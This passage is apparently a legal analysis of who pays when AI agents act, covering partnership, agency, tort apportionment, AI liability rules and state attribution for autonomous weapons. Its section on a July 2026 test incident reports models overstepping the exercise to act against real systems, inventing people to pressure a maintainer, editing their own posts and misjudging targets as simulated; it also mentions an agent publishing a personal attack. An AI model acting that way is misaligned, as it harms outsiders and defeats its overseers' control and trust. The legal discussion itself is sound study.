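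Many contracts state that nothing in them creates a partnership. Such a clause is evidence of what the parties intended, but it cannot undo a partnership that exists in substance. In *Weiner v Harris* (1910), the English Court of Appeal explained that courts disregard such a declaration and examine the transaction itself. Texas gives businesses more freedom, at least as between themselves. Its supreme court held in *Energy Transfer v Enterprise* (2020) that two pipeline companies had validly agreed not to become partners until their boards approved and they signed final contracts, which defeated a claim worth more than $500 million. A supplier that had never seen such a clause would have a better argument for ignoring it than a party to the contract.

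Y and Z would do better to put the venture into a separate company. The American act does not treat a company formed under another statute as a partnership, and shareholders are not its agents merely because they own part of it. X might still have authority to bind that company, but the company alone would normally owe the debt. Y and Z would risk what they had invested, plus anything they had guaranteed.

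### The valve contract

Suppose the three firms have not formed a separate company, split the profits equally, and each have one vote on a management committee. The venture is probably a partnership. Buying valves is ordinary business for a firm that makes pumps, so the contract binds the venture even at a foolish price. Y and Z are liable for the venture's debts, although American law usually requires the supplier to exhaust the venture's own assets first. If the program had bought an office tower, Y and Z would have a good defence, because that is not ordinary business for a pump maker.

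Suppose Y and Z each keep their own profits and pay X a fixed fee to run their purchasing. The three are probably not partners, so the supplier must show authority or ratification to bind Y and Z. Details that hardly mattered before may now decide the case.

The supplier might point out that the program's emails carried a logo combining all three names. *CSX* suggests that this is not enough, since a logo, like an email address, shows a connection but not what anyone may sign. The supplier's case is stronger if Y and Z let X introduce the program on a joint website as the group's purchasing department. That description is more like a job title, from which outsiders can infer what its holder may do. American and British partnership law can also make people liable as partners if they let others present them that way. Y and Z could therefore be liable if the website called the three firms partners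 and the supplier relied on this.

Suppose next that Y and Z had told X to cap the program's purchases at 500,000, but X forgot to enter the cap and the supplier did not know there was one. If Y and Z had presented the program as their purchasing department, and orders of 3 million were normal in the trade, *Kidd* suggests that the cap would not protect them. It would not protect them in a partnership either, because an outsider loses only if it knew of the limit or had received notice of it. Under the American act, even filing the limit on a public register is generally not enough to protect them, except in transfers of land. Y and Z could still claim against X for ignoring their instructions, but that claim is worth little if X cannot pay.

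Silence may be more dangerous than either of these. Suppose Y learns of the contract on Monday, three days before the supplier is due to start making the valves. Y knows the supplier thinks it is dealing with all three firms, but says nothing. Under the Restatement's separate rule of estoppel, Y may be liable if it has notice of the mistaken belief, takes no reasonable steps to correct it, and the supplier justifiably changes its position to its detriment, for instance by buying the brass. Y need not have given any sign that X had authority.

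If Y also takes delivery and fits the valves into its pumps, it has probably ratified the contract, provided it knew the material facts, including the price. That knowledge is harder to prove if no one at Y opened the automated alert, though a firm that deliberately avoids learning the facts may bear the risk of not knowing them.

### How well agency law fits AI

Kolt argues that the problems agency law developed to handle recur when people delegate to software, though he does not argue that a program is a legal agent. A user may know little about what an AI agent can do before deploying it, and may struggle to tell afterwards whether it did the job well. Instructions are also incomplete. Kolt's example is a program told to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform to use or what to sell, so the program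 has to exercise discretion. Under agency law, a human agent should interpret such an instruction as the principal would reasonably want, and should sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, so that they ask more often.

Loyalty is harder to carry over. The company that built an AI agent has its own interests, even though the agent may have none, and the agent might use a customer's confidential information to write advertisements or train new models. In a venture, X's interests also matter. If X owns shares in the valve supplier, a small change to the program's settings could send orders there, and Y and Z might never notice.

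Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on software. A commission can motivate a human broker but not necessarily a program, whose failures often come from incompetence rather than greed. Monitoring is difficult when a program acts faster than people can follow, and people have trouble checking systems designed to outperform them. Programs can also delegate work to other programs. The Restatement lets an agent appoint a subagent if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. It is unclear what it would mean for a program to hold such a belief.

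Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. An AI agent cannot buy anything online unless the seller's system allows it, normally through an API, a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to find books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The sellers' competing pricing algorithms have pushed the cheapest copy of one book to $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, and the card company declines the payment.

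This works for a consumer with a credit card. Companies often buy on credit and receive the invoice weeks later, so no bank would have stopped the valve order. Even if a card is declined, the contract may stand and the buyer may still owe the price. Desai and Riedl's observation that software can require an outsider to know who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends is more useful to a venture. If every order from X's program stated the 500,000 cap and the supplier's system had to acknowledge it, the supplier could hardly claim ignorance. Because the cap would no longer be secret, the rule in *Kidd* would not apply.

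Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt's proposal that AI agents should take account of many people's interests, because it does not settle whose preferences take priority when they conflict. X, Y and Z would face this problem whenever the program had to choose between a cheap part for Y and a fast delivery for Z. But Desai and Riedl agree with Kolt on loyalty. They think computer science has neglected it, and that developers should build it into how they align their systems with users' wishes.

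*Agents Aren't Agents* objects to the analogy between AI agents and human agents. A human agent normally carries out one person's instructions. Several parties steer an AI agent at once, and developers' instructions can override the user's for safety reasons, so the program cannot give any user undivided loyalty. Such loyalty would also be undesirable, since a program that obeyed its user completely would help with crimes.

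The paper describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent, and the paper argues that the company should take full responsibility for what its software does. Authors who believe the software itself owes them loyalty may rely on it too much, then discover that LitAI's terms of service limit what they can claim.

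The dispute makes little difference to the valve supplier, because the program's acts are X's whether or not it resembles a human agent. It matters more to Y and Z. The critics are right that Y and Z should expect loyalty from X, not from the program. If X is their partner, it owes them duties of loyalty and care, and blaming the software does not excuse a purchase that favoured X's own subsidiary. Kolt's analysis is still useful for working out what Y and Z should ask X to disclose, and Desai and Riedl's for deciding which limits X should build into the program.

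### States cannot sign for their allies

No rule like section 301 applies to states. A, B and C do not become each other's agents by patrolling together, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Suppose D's coastguard radios A's vessel after the sinking, and the vessel's software replies that "the patrol" will stay 20 miles from D's coast. C has made no promise to D, even if its flag appears beside A's on every document about the patrol.

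C could give A power to make such promises. Liechtenstein did something similar in 1923, when it signed a customs treaty that lets Switzerland negotiate and conclude trade and customs agreements on its behalf. But C would have to grant this power deliberately, and a general agreement to cooperate at sea would not normally do so.

C's own officials can commit it more easily. The Vienna Convention presumes that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can conclude treaties for their countries. Their statements can bind a state even without a treaty. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that this bound Norway. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements, including the president's, had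 bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The court accepted in 2006 that other ministers may be able to bind a state on matters within their field, so a remark by C's defence minister about the patrol could bind C. But the speaker must intend to bind the state, and a court would read an offhand remark narrowly.

An automated radio message is unlikely to bind even A, since nobody with the power to commit the country made it. That might change if A's defence minister had announced that D could treat the vessel's messages as A's undertakings, because the commitment would then come from the minister's announcement.

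The law of treaties also has closely similar rules on secret limits and ratification. A government that authorises a representative to accept a treaty only on certain conditions generally cannot rely on those conditions later unless it told the other negotiating states in advance. Edison's company lost for much the same reason. If someone without authority concludes a treaty, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

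Silence can also amount to acceptance. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case (1962), the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted a map placing a disputed temple in Cambodia, largely because it had failed to object for decades. C would not lose its rights by ignoring one radio message for a week, but its position would be weaker if D openly relied on the 20-mile promise for years while C knew this and kept its own ships outside the line. C's foreign minister could settle the matter at once by telling D that C stood by the promise. If the minister also endorsed the sinking as C's own act, C could become responsible for that too, under the separate rules on adopting another's conduct.

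## Which partners pay when the agent does damage

Suppose the outsider that lost 12 million is a warehouse company. X's purchasing program was looking for a cheaper supplier when it logged into the company's computers and wiped them. X is the obvious defendant but is insolvent, so the company's lawyers try to recover the money from Y and Z.

Y or Z may be liable if it was careless or supplied a defective product. The law can also make a firm pay for what an employee or business partner did, even if the firm itself did nothing wrong.

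### A partner's own carelessness

In negligence, the warehouse generally has to show that a firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and foreseeably caused the loss. Suppose a court finds all three firms negligent and puts 70% of the fault on X, 20% on Y and 10% on Z. X did not test the program before letting it log into outside systems. Y supplied a list of suppliers' servers that included an outdated address. Z had agreed to watch the program's alerts overnight but missed two. Without that agreement, Z might have owed nothing, because tort law seldom requires anyone to prevent harm that somebody else is causing.

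Fault may be hard to prove. Solicitors Journal describes two 2026 documents on how existing law applies: a Singapore government discussion paper on AI agents and a non-binding statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of practitioners and academics. Both suggest that contract and negligence law can handle many cases with some adaptation. But contracts offer little protection to a victim who never signed one, and it is unclear what reasonable care means when the user cannot predict what the system will do.

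In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, if they see the technology as useful. Anat Lior, another law professor, points out in the same article that a victim need not always explain the software. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court might likewise infer fault from a purchasing program's presence on a stranger's server. This inference helps mostly against X, which ran the program. To hold Y and Z liable, the warehouse would still need evidence of the bad address and the missed alerts.

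Foreseeability is a further problem, since none of the three firms expected the program to wipe a warehouse's records. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses Lior's suggestion that courts ask whether failures of that general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not divide the fault among several firms.

A partner that made no mistake of its own may still be liable for helping. Yao cites section 876 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which covers people who pursue a common design with a wrongdoer or knowingly give substantial assistance to a breach of duty. Paying towards a lawful purchasing program would rarely make a partner liable. Y would be much more likely to be liable if it kept sending data while knowing that X was using the program to get into competitors' systems.

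Liability also depends on the kind of loss. If the program had only blocked the warehouse's website for a week, the lost sales would be pure economic loss, which strangers can rarely recover in negligence in England and many American states. Wiped computers look more like damaged property, although courts disagree about whether losing data alone counts as damage.

### Borrowed workers

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. A program is not an employee. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK taskforce considers the traditional rules difficult to apply directly to AI, but an employer may still be vicariously liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work. The warehouse would therefore look for an employee who caused the harm, such as the engineer who entered the wrong setting.

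In a joint venture that engineer may be on Y's payroll and take instructions from X. English courts long assumed that only one employer could be vicariously liable for a given act, so they had to choose one. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver injured someone. The contract said the driver was to be the hirer's servant. The House of Lords still held the harbour authority liable, because the hirer could tell him which cargo to move but not how to work the crane.

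In *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005), the Court of Appeal abandoned the assumption that only one employer can be liable for a worker's negligence. A factory owner had ordered air conditioning from a contractor. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains that the contractor passed the work to a second firm, Darwell, which got its fitters and fitters' mates from a third, CAT. A fitter's mate then flooded the factory through "momentary foolishness", as quoted in XpertHR's *Employer's liability*. The court asked who was responsible for preventing the negligent act and concluded that both Darwell and CAT were. Each firm had to pay half of the damages.

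Whether two employers are both liable for a worker's actions depends on whether both control the work. Building Law Monthly's *Dual Vicarious Liability Is Legally Possible* considers dual liability most likely when one employer hires out workers to another and both keep control over what they do. A few months after *Viasystems*, the same court ruled on a claim by a man badly injured by a nightclub bouncer whom a security company had supplied. Law Gazette's *Bounced into liability* reports that the claimant relied on both *Mersey Docks* and *Viasystems*. The court held only the nightclub liable, because it had taken over control of the bouncer's work.

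If Y lends X an engineer and managers at both firms could have stopped the faulty change, the warehouse may be able to claim the whole loss from Y. If Y sends the engineer to X and never checks on them again, the nightclub case gives Y a better defence. This is an awkward result for anyone who wants partners to supervise each other's AI.

Yao goes further and applies employment law's categories to the AI system. If the user specifies only the goal and the system chooses the means, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, and customers are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. If the system pursues a goal that no human gave it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a private errand for which the employer is not liable. In that case, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

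Both comparisons have a serious weakness. The victim of a careless contractor or a wandering employee can sue that person, but an AI agent cannot absorb or share liability, as the law firm Venable observes in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*. Each excuse the user gains therefore leaves the victim with fewer parties to sue. Yao does not excuse users entirely. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had let the agent blog and had not read the post. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent, whether the operator ignored warning signs, and whether the developer had built in any review before publication.

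### Joint enterprise and partnership

Many American courts hold each member of a joint enterprise liable for the others' negligence. The members must have an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose and an equal right to a say in how the enterprise runs, even if they don't use that right. *Texas Department of Transportation v. Able* (2000) concerned a head-on collision in a Houston carpool lane that the state's transport department owned and the city's transit authority operated. The Texas Supreme Court held that the two bodies were in a joint enterprise, so the department was liable for the authority's negligence.

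The equal-control requirement protects many supporting partners. If Z can comment on the program's settings but X can ignore them, Z probably lacks an equal right of control. If each firm has one vote and a majority can switch the program off, the warehouse has a much better case against Z, even if Z never attended a meeting.

If the three firms have formed a partnership, intentionally or not, the warehouse does not need to prove equal control. Under section 305 of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act, a partnership is liable for injury caused by a partner's wrongful act in the ordinary course of the partnership's business or with the partnership's authority. Section 306 makes all the partners jointly and severally liable for the partnership's obligations. To decide whether an act was in the ordinary course of business, courts tend to look at the kind of work the partner was doing. X was looking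 for suppliers, which manufacturing ventures do routinely, though it did so negligently. This weakens the objection Y and Z might raise, that wiping a stranger's computers is not ordinary business.

Section 306 makes an exception for firms registered as limited liability partnerships, whose partners are not personally liable for the firm's debts merely because they are partners. They remain liable for their own negligence, so registration would help Z less if Z had missed the alerts.

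### Dividing the 12 million

On the court's percentages, X's share of the loss is 8.4 million, Y's is 2.4 million and Z's is 1.2 million. X cannot pay anything.

Under joint and several liability, the warehouse can collect all 12 million from Y, which then has recourse against Z. If the court divides X's unpaid share between Y and Z in proportion to their fault, Y takes 5.6 million and Z takes 2.8 million, because Y was twice as much at fault. Z then owes Y 4 million in all, and Y bears the other 8 million, which is two thirds of the loss, although it was 20% at fault.

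Under several liability, each firm pays only its own share. The warehouse receives 3.6 million and absorbs the other 8.4 million, although it did nothing wrong.

Courts do not always divide an insolvent party's share among the others. If Z had to pay only its own 1.2 million, Y would owe the remaining 10.8 million. Partnership law can produce a different split, because partners normally share losses in the same proportions as profits. With equal profit shares, each firm would owe 4 million, and Y and Z would then split X's 4 million equally.

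| Rule (X insolvent, amounts in millions) | Warehouse receives | Y bears | Z bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, X's share spread by fault | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Joint and several, X's share not spread | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| Several only | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Partnership with equal profit shares | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The second row assumes that the warehouse sues Y, and all the rows assume that Z can pay. If Z also fails while Y is pursuing it, Y bears the full 12 million under any rule except several liability.

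The rule depends on where the warehouse sues. Texas generally imposes joint and several liability only on a defendant that is more than half at fault, so the warehouse would receive 3.6 million there unless it could prove a partnership or joint enterprise. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, including the warehouse's, but not for losses such as pain and suffering. The partners can agree to divide the liability differently between themselves, but that agreement does not bind the warehouse.

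Whether Z bears 10% or 15% of the fault may therefore matter less to Z than whether X can pay damages. If the main wrongdoer has no money, claimants have reason to sue a small contributor who does.

### Deepwater Horizon

The best real test of what a non-operating partner pays is an oil industry accident. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing eleven workers and destroying the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. BP operated the well and owned 65% of the lease. Anadarko, an American oil company, owned 25%, and MOEX Offshore, part of the Japanese Mitsui group, owned 10%. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had cemented the well.

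In 2011 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who handled the litigation, dismissed the negligence claims against Anadarko and MOEX, the two passive owners, because they had no control over the drilling and no duty to intervene. In 2014 he assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean, 3% to Halliburton and none to Anadarko or MOEX.

MOEX and Anadarko were still liable as owners, because the Clean Water Act imposes civil penalties on the owner of a facility that spills oil, whether or not the owner was careless. MOEX settled with the US government and the Gulf states in 2012 for $90 million, including $20 million for environmental projects. Anadarko fought its penalty in court, where the government sought more than $1 billion. In 2015 Barbier set the penalty at $159.5 million, partly because Anadarko was not at fault.

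BP billed its partners much larger sums for the clean-up under their operating agreement, which shared the well's costs in proportion to ownership. Anadarko refused to pay, arguing that BP's gross negligence or wilful misconduct released it from the obligation. Both partners settled with BP in 2011, before the dispute reached judgment. MOEX paid $1.065 billion, and Anadarko paid $4 billion and gave up its share of the lease. In return, BP agreed to cover most claims for damages against them, but not fines or penalties. Anadarko paid BP about 25 times as much as it paid the government.

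The payment makes more sense given what Anadarko still risked. Barbier held in 2012 that Anadarko was jointly and severally liable with BP under the Oil Pollution Act, which covers clean-up costs and damages. If BP had gone bankrupt, the government and coastal businesses would have had good reason to pursue Anadarko. BP's promise to cover Anadarko was worth having because BP stayed solvent.

Other contracts also moved the cost away from the party at fault. In the drilling contract, BP promised to cover Transocean against pollution claims from the well, and Barbier enforced this for compensatory damages. Transocean, which was 30% at fault, could therefore pass a large part of those claims on to BP.

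The contractual part of the Anadarko case applies to X's program, but the statutory part does not transfer easily, since no equivalent of the Clean Water Act makes the co-owner of purchasing software pay regardless of fault. Z could defeat the warehouse's claim, then receive a demand from Y under a clause that makes the partners share "all costs of the program". An exception for gross negligence may help Z, but Anadarko had such an argument and still chose to pay billions.

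### New rules for AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither X nor the developer of its model could use that defence. Nor could Y if it had modified the program for its own purchases.

Under the act, a defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was more at fault. In the warehouse's case, AB 316 would prevent all three firms from blaming the program, but they could still blame one another. Yao notes that the act does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

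The European Union has changed its rules on defective products more substantially. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to Solicitors Journal, the directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defects even without proof of fault. A company can also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and then makes it available. If X bought a purchasing program, retrained it heavily and supplied it to Y and Z, X might count as its manufacturer.

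Under the directive, if a defective component made the whole product defective, the victim can claim against the maker of the component or of the product. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so if the program's developer was solvent, the victim could collect everything from it without working out which component went wrong. The companies can seek recourse from one another under national law, but a small software company may agree with the manufacturer using its component that the manufacturer will not seek recourse against it.

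A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant has shown that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

None of this would help the warehouse, because the directive compensates only natural persons. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The employer would have no claim under the directive for its 12 million in losses, though a warehouse worker might have one if the program had also wiped the family photographs on the worker's own laptop.

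The proposed AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to the warehouse. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 to help individuals and businesses bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A company that suffers damage in Europe must therefore still rely mainly on ordinary national rules of fault and proof.

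American product law is less settled, partly because courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly contributed to the underlying model. The ruling suggests that partners that supply a model could face similar claims even when someone else runs the service, though it did not decide whether either company was liable.

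### Agents from several developers

Companies that sell AI agents mostly get their models from outside suppliers or adapt open-source ones, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). The agents may then pass work to other companies' agents. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers a case in which Company X's agent hands a task to Company Y's, which calls on Company Z's. The harm in this case comes from a combination of agents that no human chose.

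Srinivasan argues that present law fits this badly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts before selling the product, but an orchestrating agent, which divides up the task and delegates it, may choose other agents while it is running. A victim who sues all three developers must show what each contributed, which may be impossible if nobody recorded what the agents sent one another. Srinivasan also criticises AB 316 for not specifying which company loses the autonomy defence. That criticism is weaker than the others, because the act applies to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, though it provides no way to divide the damages among them.

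Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. The record could show whether Y's outdated address or X's instructions sent the program to the warehouse, but not whether sending an outdated address was negligent. The companies would also have to store large amounts of confidential data, and the company that keeps the record may have reason to lose it. Yao has a good answer to this last problem, which is that a court could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the records if they are missing or selective.

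Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Otherwise, Srinivasan argues, even a perfect record might not show whom to sue. But the developer is often the wrong defendant. Thousands of companies may use the same model, and one of these customers may have given the agent access to a stranger's server. An identity standard would be more useful to victims if it also named the company that deployed the agent.

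Srinivasan offers legislators three ways to divide liability: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility. The presumption gives the victim a defendant to start with and gives the developer a reason to keep good records, which it would need to rebut the presumption. Lior similarly told Axios that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

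The main objection to the presumption is that a developer may have had no say in which other agents its system would find, or in what its customer told the system to do. The developer may respond by refusing to let its agents work with those of small companies. The presumption also does little for the victim if the orchestrating agent came from a start-up with no assets or insurance.

### The July 2026 test

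In July 2026, a government test put outsiders at risk from an agent that one organisation had built and another was running. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, states that agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

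AISI ran the test on its own research systems. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as a trusted testing partner, had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI then notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted others who were affected.

AISI and Anthropic each investigated, and both accepted part of the responsibility. AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, that it had no system for monitoring the test live, and that errors in some task descriptions had made the exercise seem impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and several others to a failure of operational security and two faults in the company's models: motivated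 reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them after asking testers to adopt new precautions.

Anthropic and AISI both published fuller studies on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the exercise for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. This evidence shifts some of the blame towards the developers, but AISI (2026) accepts that a test environment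 must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Nobody has a substantial claim for damages because the incident caused no damage, though Lowenstein, an American law firm, suggests that GitHub may have a claim for breach of its terms of service. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and a company that used it had lost 12 million. AISI's admissions would support a negligence claim against AISI. AISI could reply that its settings were common practice in such tests, which would help but would not be a complete defence. The company might also face state immunity if it sued AISI outside Britain. If the company sued Anthropic, it could argue that the danger was foreseeable because Anthropic had described both of the model's faults in earlier publications. Anthropic could reply that AISI could have read the same publications before opening the internet connection.

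Liability might be divided differently in a case like Anthropic's own incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. Lowenstein names the partner as Irregular and notes that the three organisations affected had not detected the activity themselves. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the same partner had built all four tests and that the models had been told they had no internet access. AISI had opened its connection on purpose, but here the connection was a mistake, so a court would want to know which company had agreed to check it.

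Courts may not get to answer these questions soon. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that same month, but Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue.

The AISI incident is also a useful test of Srinivasan's proposals, though only a partial one because it did not involve a chain of agents from different companies. Handoff records would have captured only some of what happened, because one agent left public messages on GitHub, an outsider's website, and later agents found and used them. Lowenstein adds that the agent edited its own earlier posts after someone challenged them, which is a strong reason to keep records where the agent cannot change them. AISI had only the provider's summaries of the model's reasoning, and warned that these might be less faithful than the original.

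GitHub would have learned from a verified identity that the agent came from Anthropic, but not that AISI was running it. A presumption against the developer would also have fallen first on Anthropic, which would have tried to rebut it by showing that AISI had opened the internet connection and written the task. A presumption against the deployer would suit this incident better, because AISI controlled the test and could stop it, but it would not help the warehouse, whose deployer is X.

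## Whose act it is when a coalition member's machine uses force

The families of the eight people who died on the fishing boat would find it harder to sue than the warehouse company would, because state immunity generally protects a foreign navy's operations from claims in national courts. Their government, D, can instead bring a state-to-state claim. Because three states took part in the patrol, D may find it harder to show whose act the sinking was than to show that it was unlawful.

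### From a sailor's act to a state's act

Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles treats the conduct of any state organ as an act of the state. An organ is any person or body that has that status under the country's own law, from a sailor to an admiral. Under Article 7, this holds even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders. In 1914, Mexican officers demanded money from a French boarding-house keeper, Jean-Baptiste Caire, and had him shot when he did not pay. Nobody had authorised this, but a claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their position and the means that came with it.

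Under Article 6, a state that borrows another state's organ answers for the organ's conduct if the organ is exercising the borrower's governmental authority. According to the Commission's commentary, the organ must work under the borrower's exclusive direction and control, not on instructions from its own state. One example is a section of a country's health service that works under another government's orders during an epidemic. Ordinary cooperation does not qualify. In 1997 an Italian warship intercepting migrants under an agreement with Albania collided with an Albanian boat, and dozens of people drowned. The European Court of Human Rights did not treat the interception as Albania's act despite the agreement.

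Article 8 covers people outside the state's own apparatus, such as a militia or a contractor. Their conduct becomes the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding standard in *Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The court still refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show effective control over the operations in which the abuses happened. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court kept its own test in 2007.

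Under Article 11, conduct that was not originally a state's own also becomes its act if the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. The International Court did not regard the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 as Iran's act, but it found that the continuing occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had approved it and decided to keep it going. Praise alone is not enough, so B's defence minister could congratulate the patrol on its vigilance without making the sinking B's act.

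The Commission's 2011 articles deal with international organisations, including the common case where a state lends troops to the United Nations. Under Article 7, the troops' conduct is the organisation's act if the organisation exercises effective control over it. *Nicaragua* used the same phrase to test whether a militia's abuses were a state's act at all. A peacekeeper's conduct is already official, so the test in Article 7 determines whether the organisation or the home state is responsible for it. According to the commentary, effective control means factual control over the particular conduct. The commentary also notes that states usually keep the power to discipline and prosecute the soldiers they lend, so the transfer is rarely complete.

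### Whether a machine breaks the link

The Commission wrote these rules with people and institutions in mind. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, recounts that some scholars have concluded a state cannot be responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless it directly and effectively controls what the machine does. They seem to have borrowed this standard from Article 8, which applies to outsiders whose acts would otherwise not be attributed to the state. A naval vessel is not an outsider, because the navy owns it, arms it and sends it to sea.

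The international lawyer Paola Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2023), holds that an autonomous weapon's use of force is unquestionably attributable to the state that fields it. The example of naval mines supports this view. A state that lays a mine has used force against whichever ship strikes it, even though nobody chose that ship.

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin bases attribution on human decisions. Operators activate the system, developers specify its goals and choose its training data, and commanders decide to deploy it. Boutin warns against relying too much on the operator, since a person who formally approves a machine's recommendations may have no real ability to evaluate them. Choices made much earlier can matter more. Boutin mentions an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies that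 had learned to look for snow in the background. If the patrol vessel had learned to recognise warships by a similarly irrelevant feature, the important decision would be the choice of training images, made months before the patrol.

Pacholska distinguishes existing autonomous weapons from fully autonomous ones, which nobody had fielded when the article appeared. Existing weapons select targets from a class that people have defined, and the state answers for the results because a commander authorised the weapon's use. A fully autonomous weapon, in Pacholska's sense, could change its own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework. If a state fielded one, Pacholska thinks it might be fairer to treat the machine as an agent of that state, much like one of its organs. "Agent" here means someone or something through which the state acts, not an agent in the contractual sense.

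Ordinarily, the same state is responsible under all three positions. They differ when the machine does something that nobody decided. Suppose A's officers tested the vessel properly and ordered it to hold fire, but it fired anyway. On Boutin's approach, D would have to trace the shot back to the decision to deploy the vessel, which may have been reasonable. If the vessel is like a state organ, the rule on disobedient officers applies and A is responsible for the shot. On Gaeta's position, A is responsible because it used the weapon, so there is no need to compare software to an officer.

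Even if D wins on attribution, it could still lose the case, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule that forces must distinguish civilians from fighters. Some read the rule as objective, so a mistaken attack on civilians breaches it regardless of what the attacker believed. Pacholska finds modest support in case law for the opposite view, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

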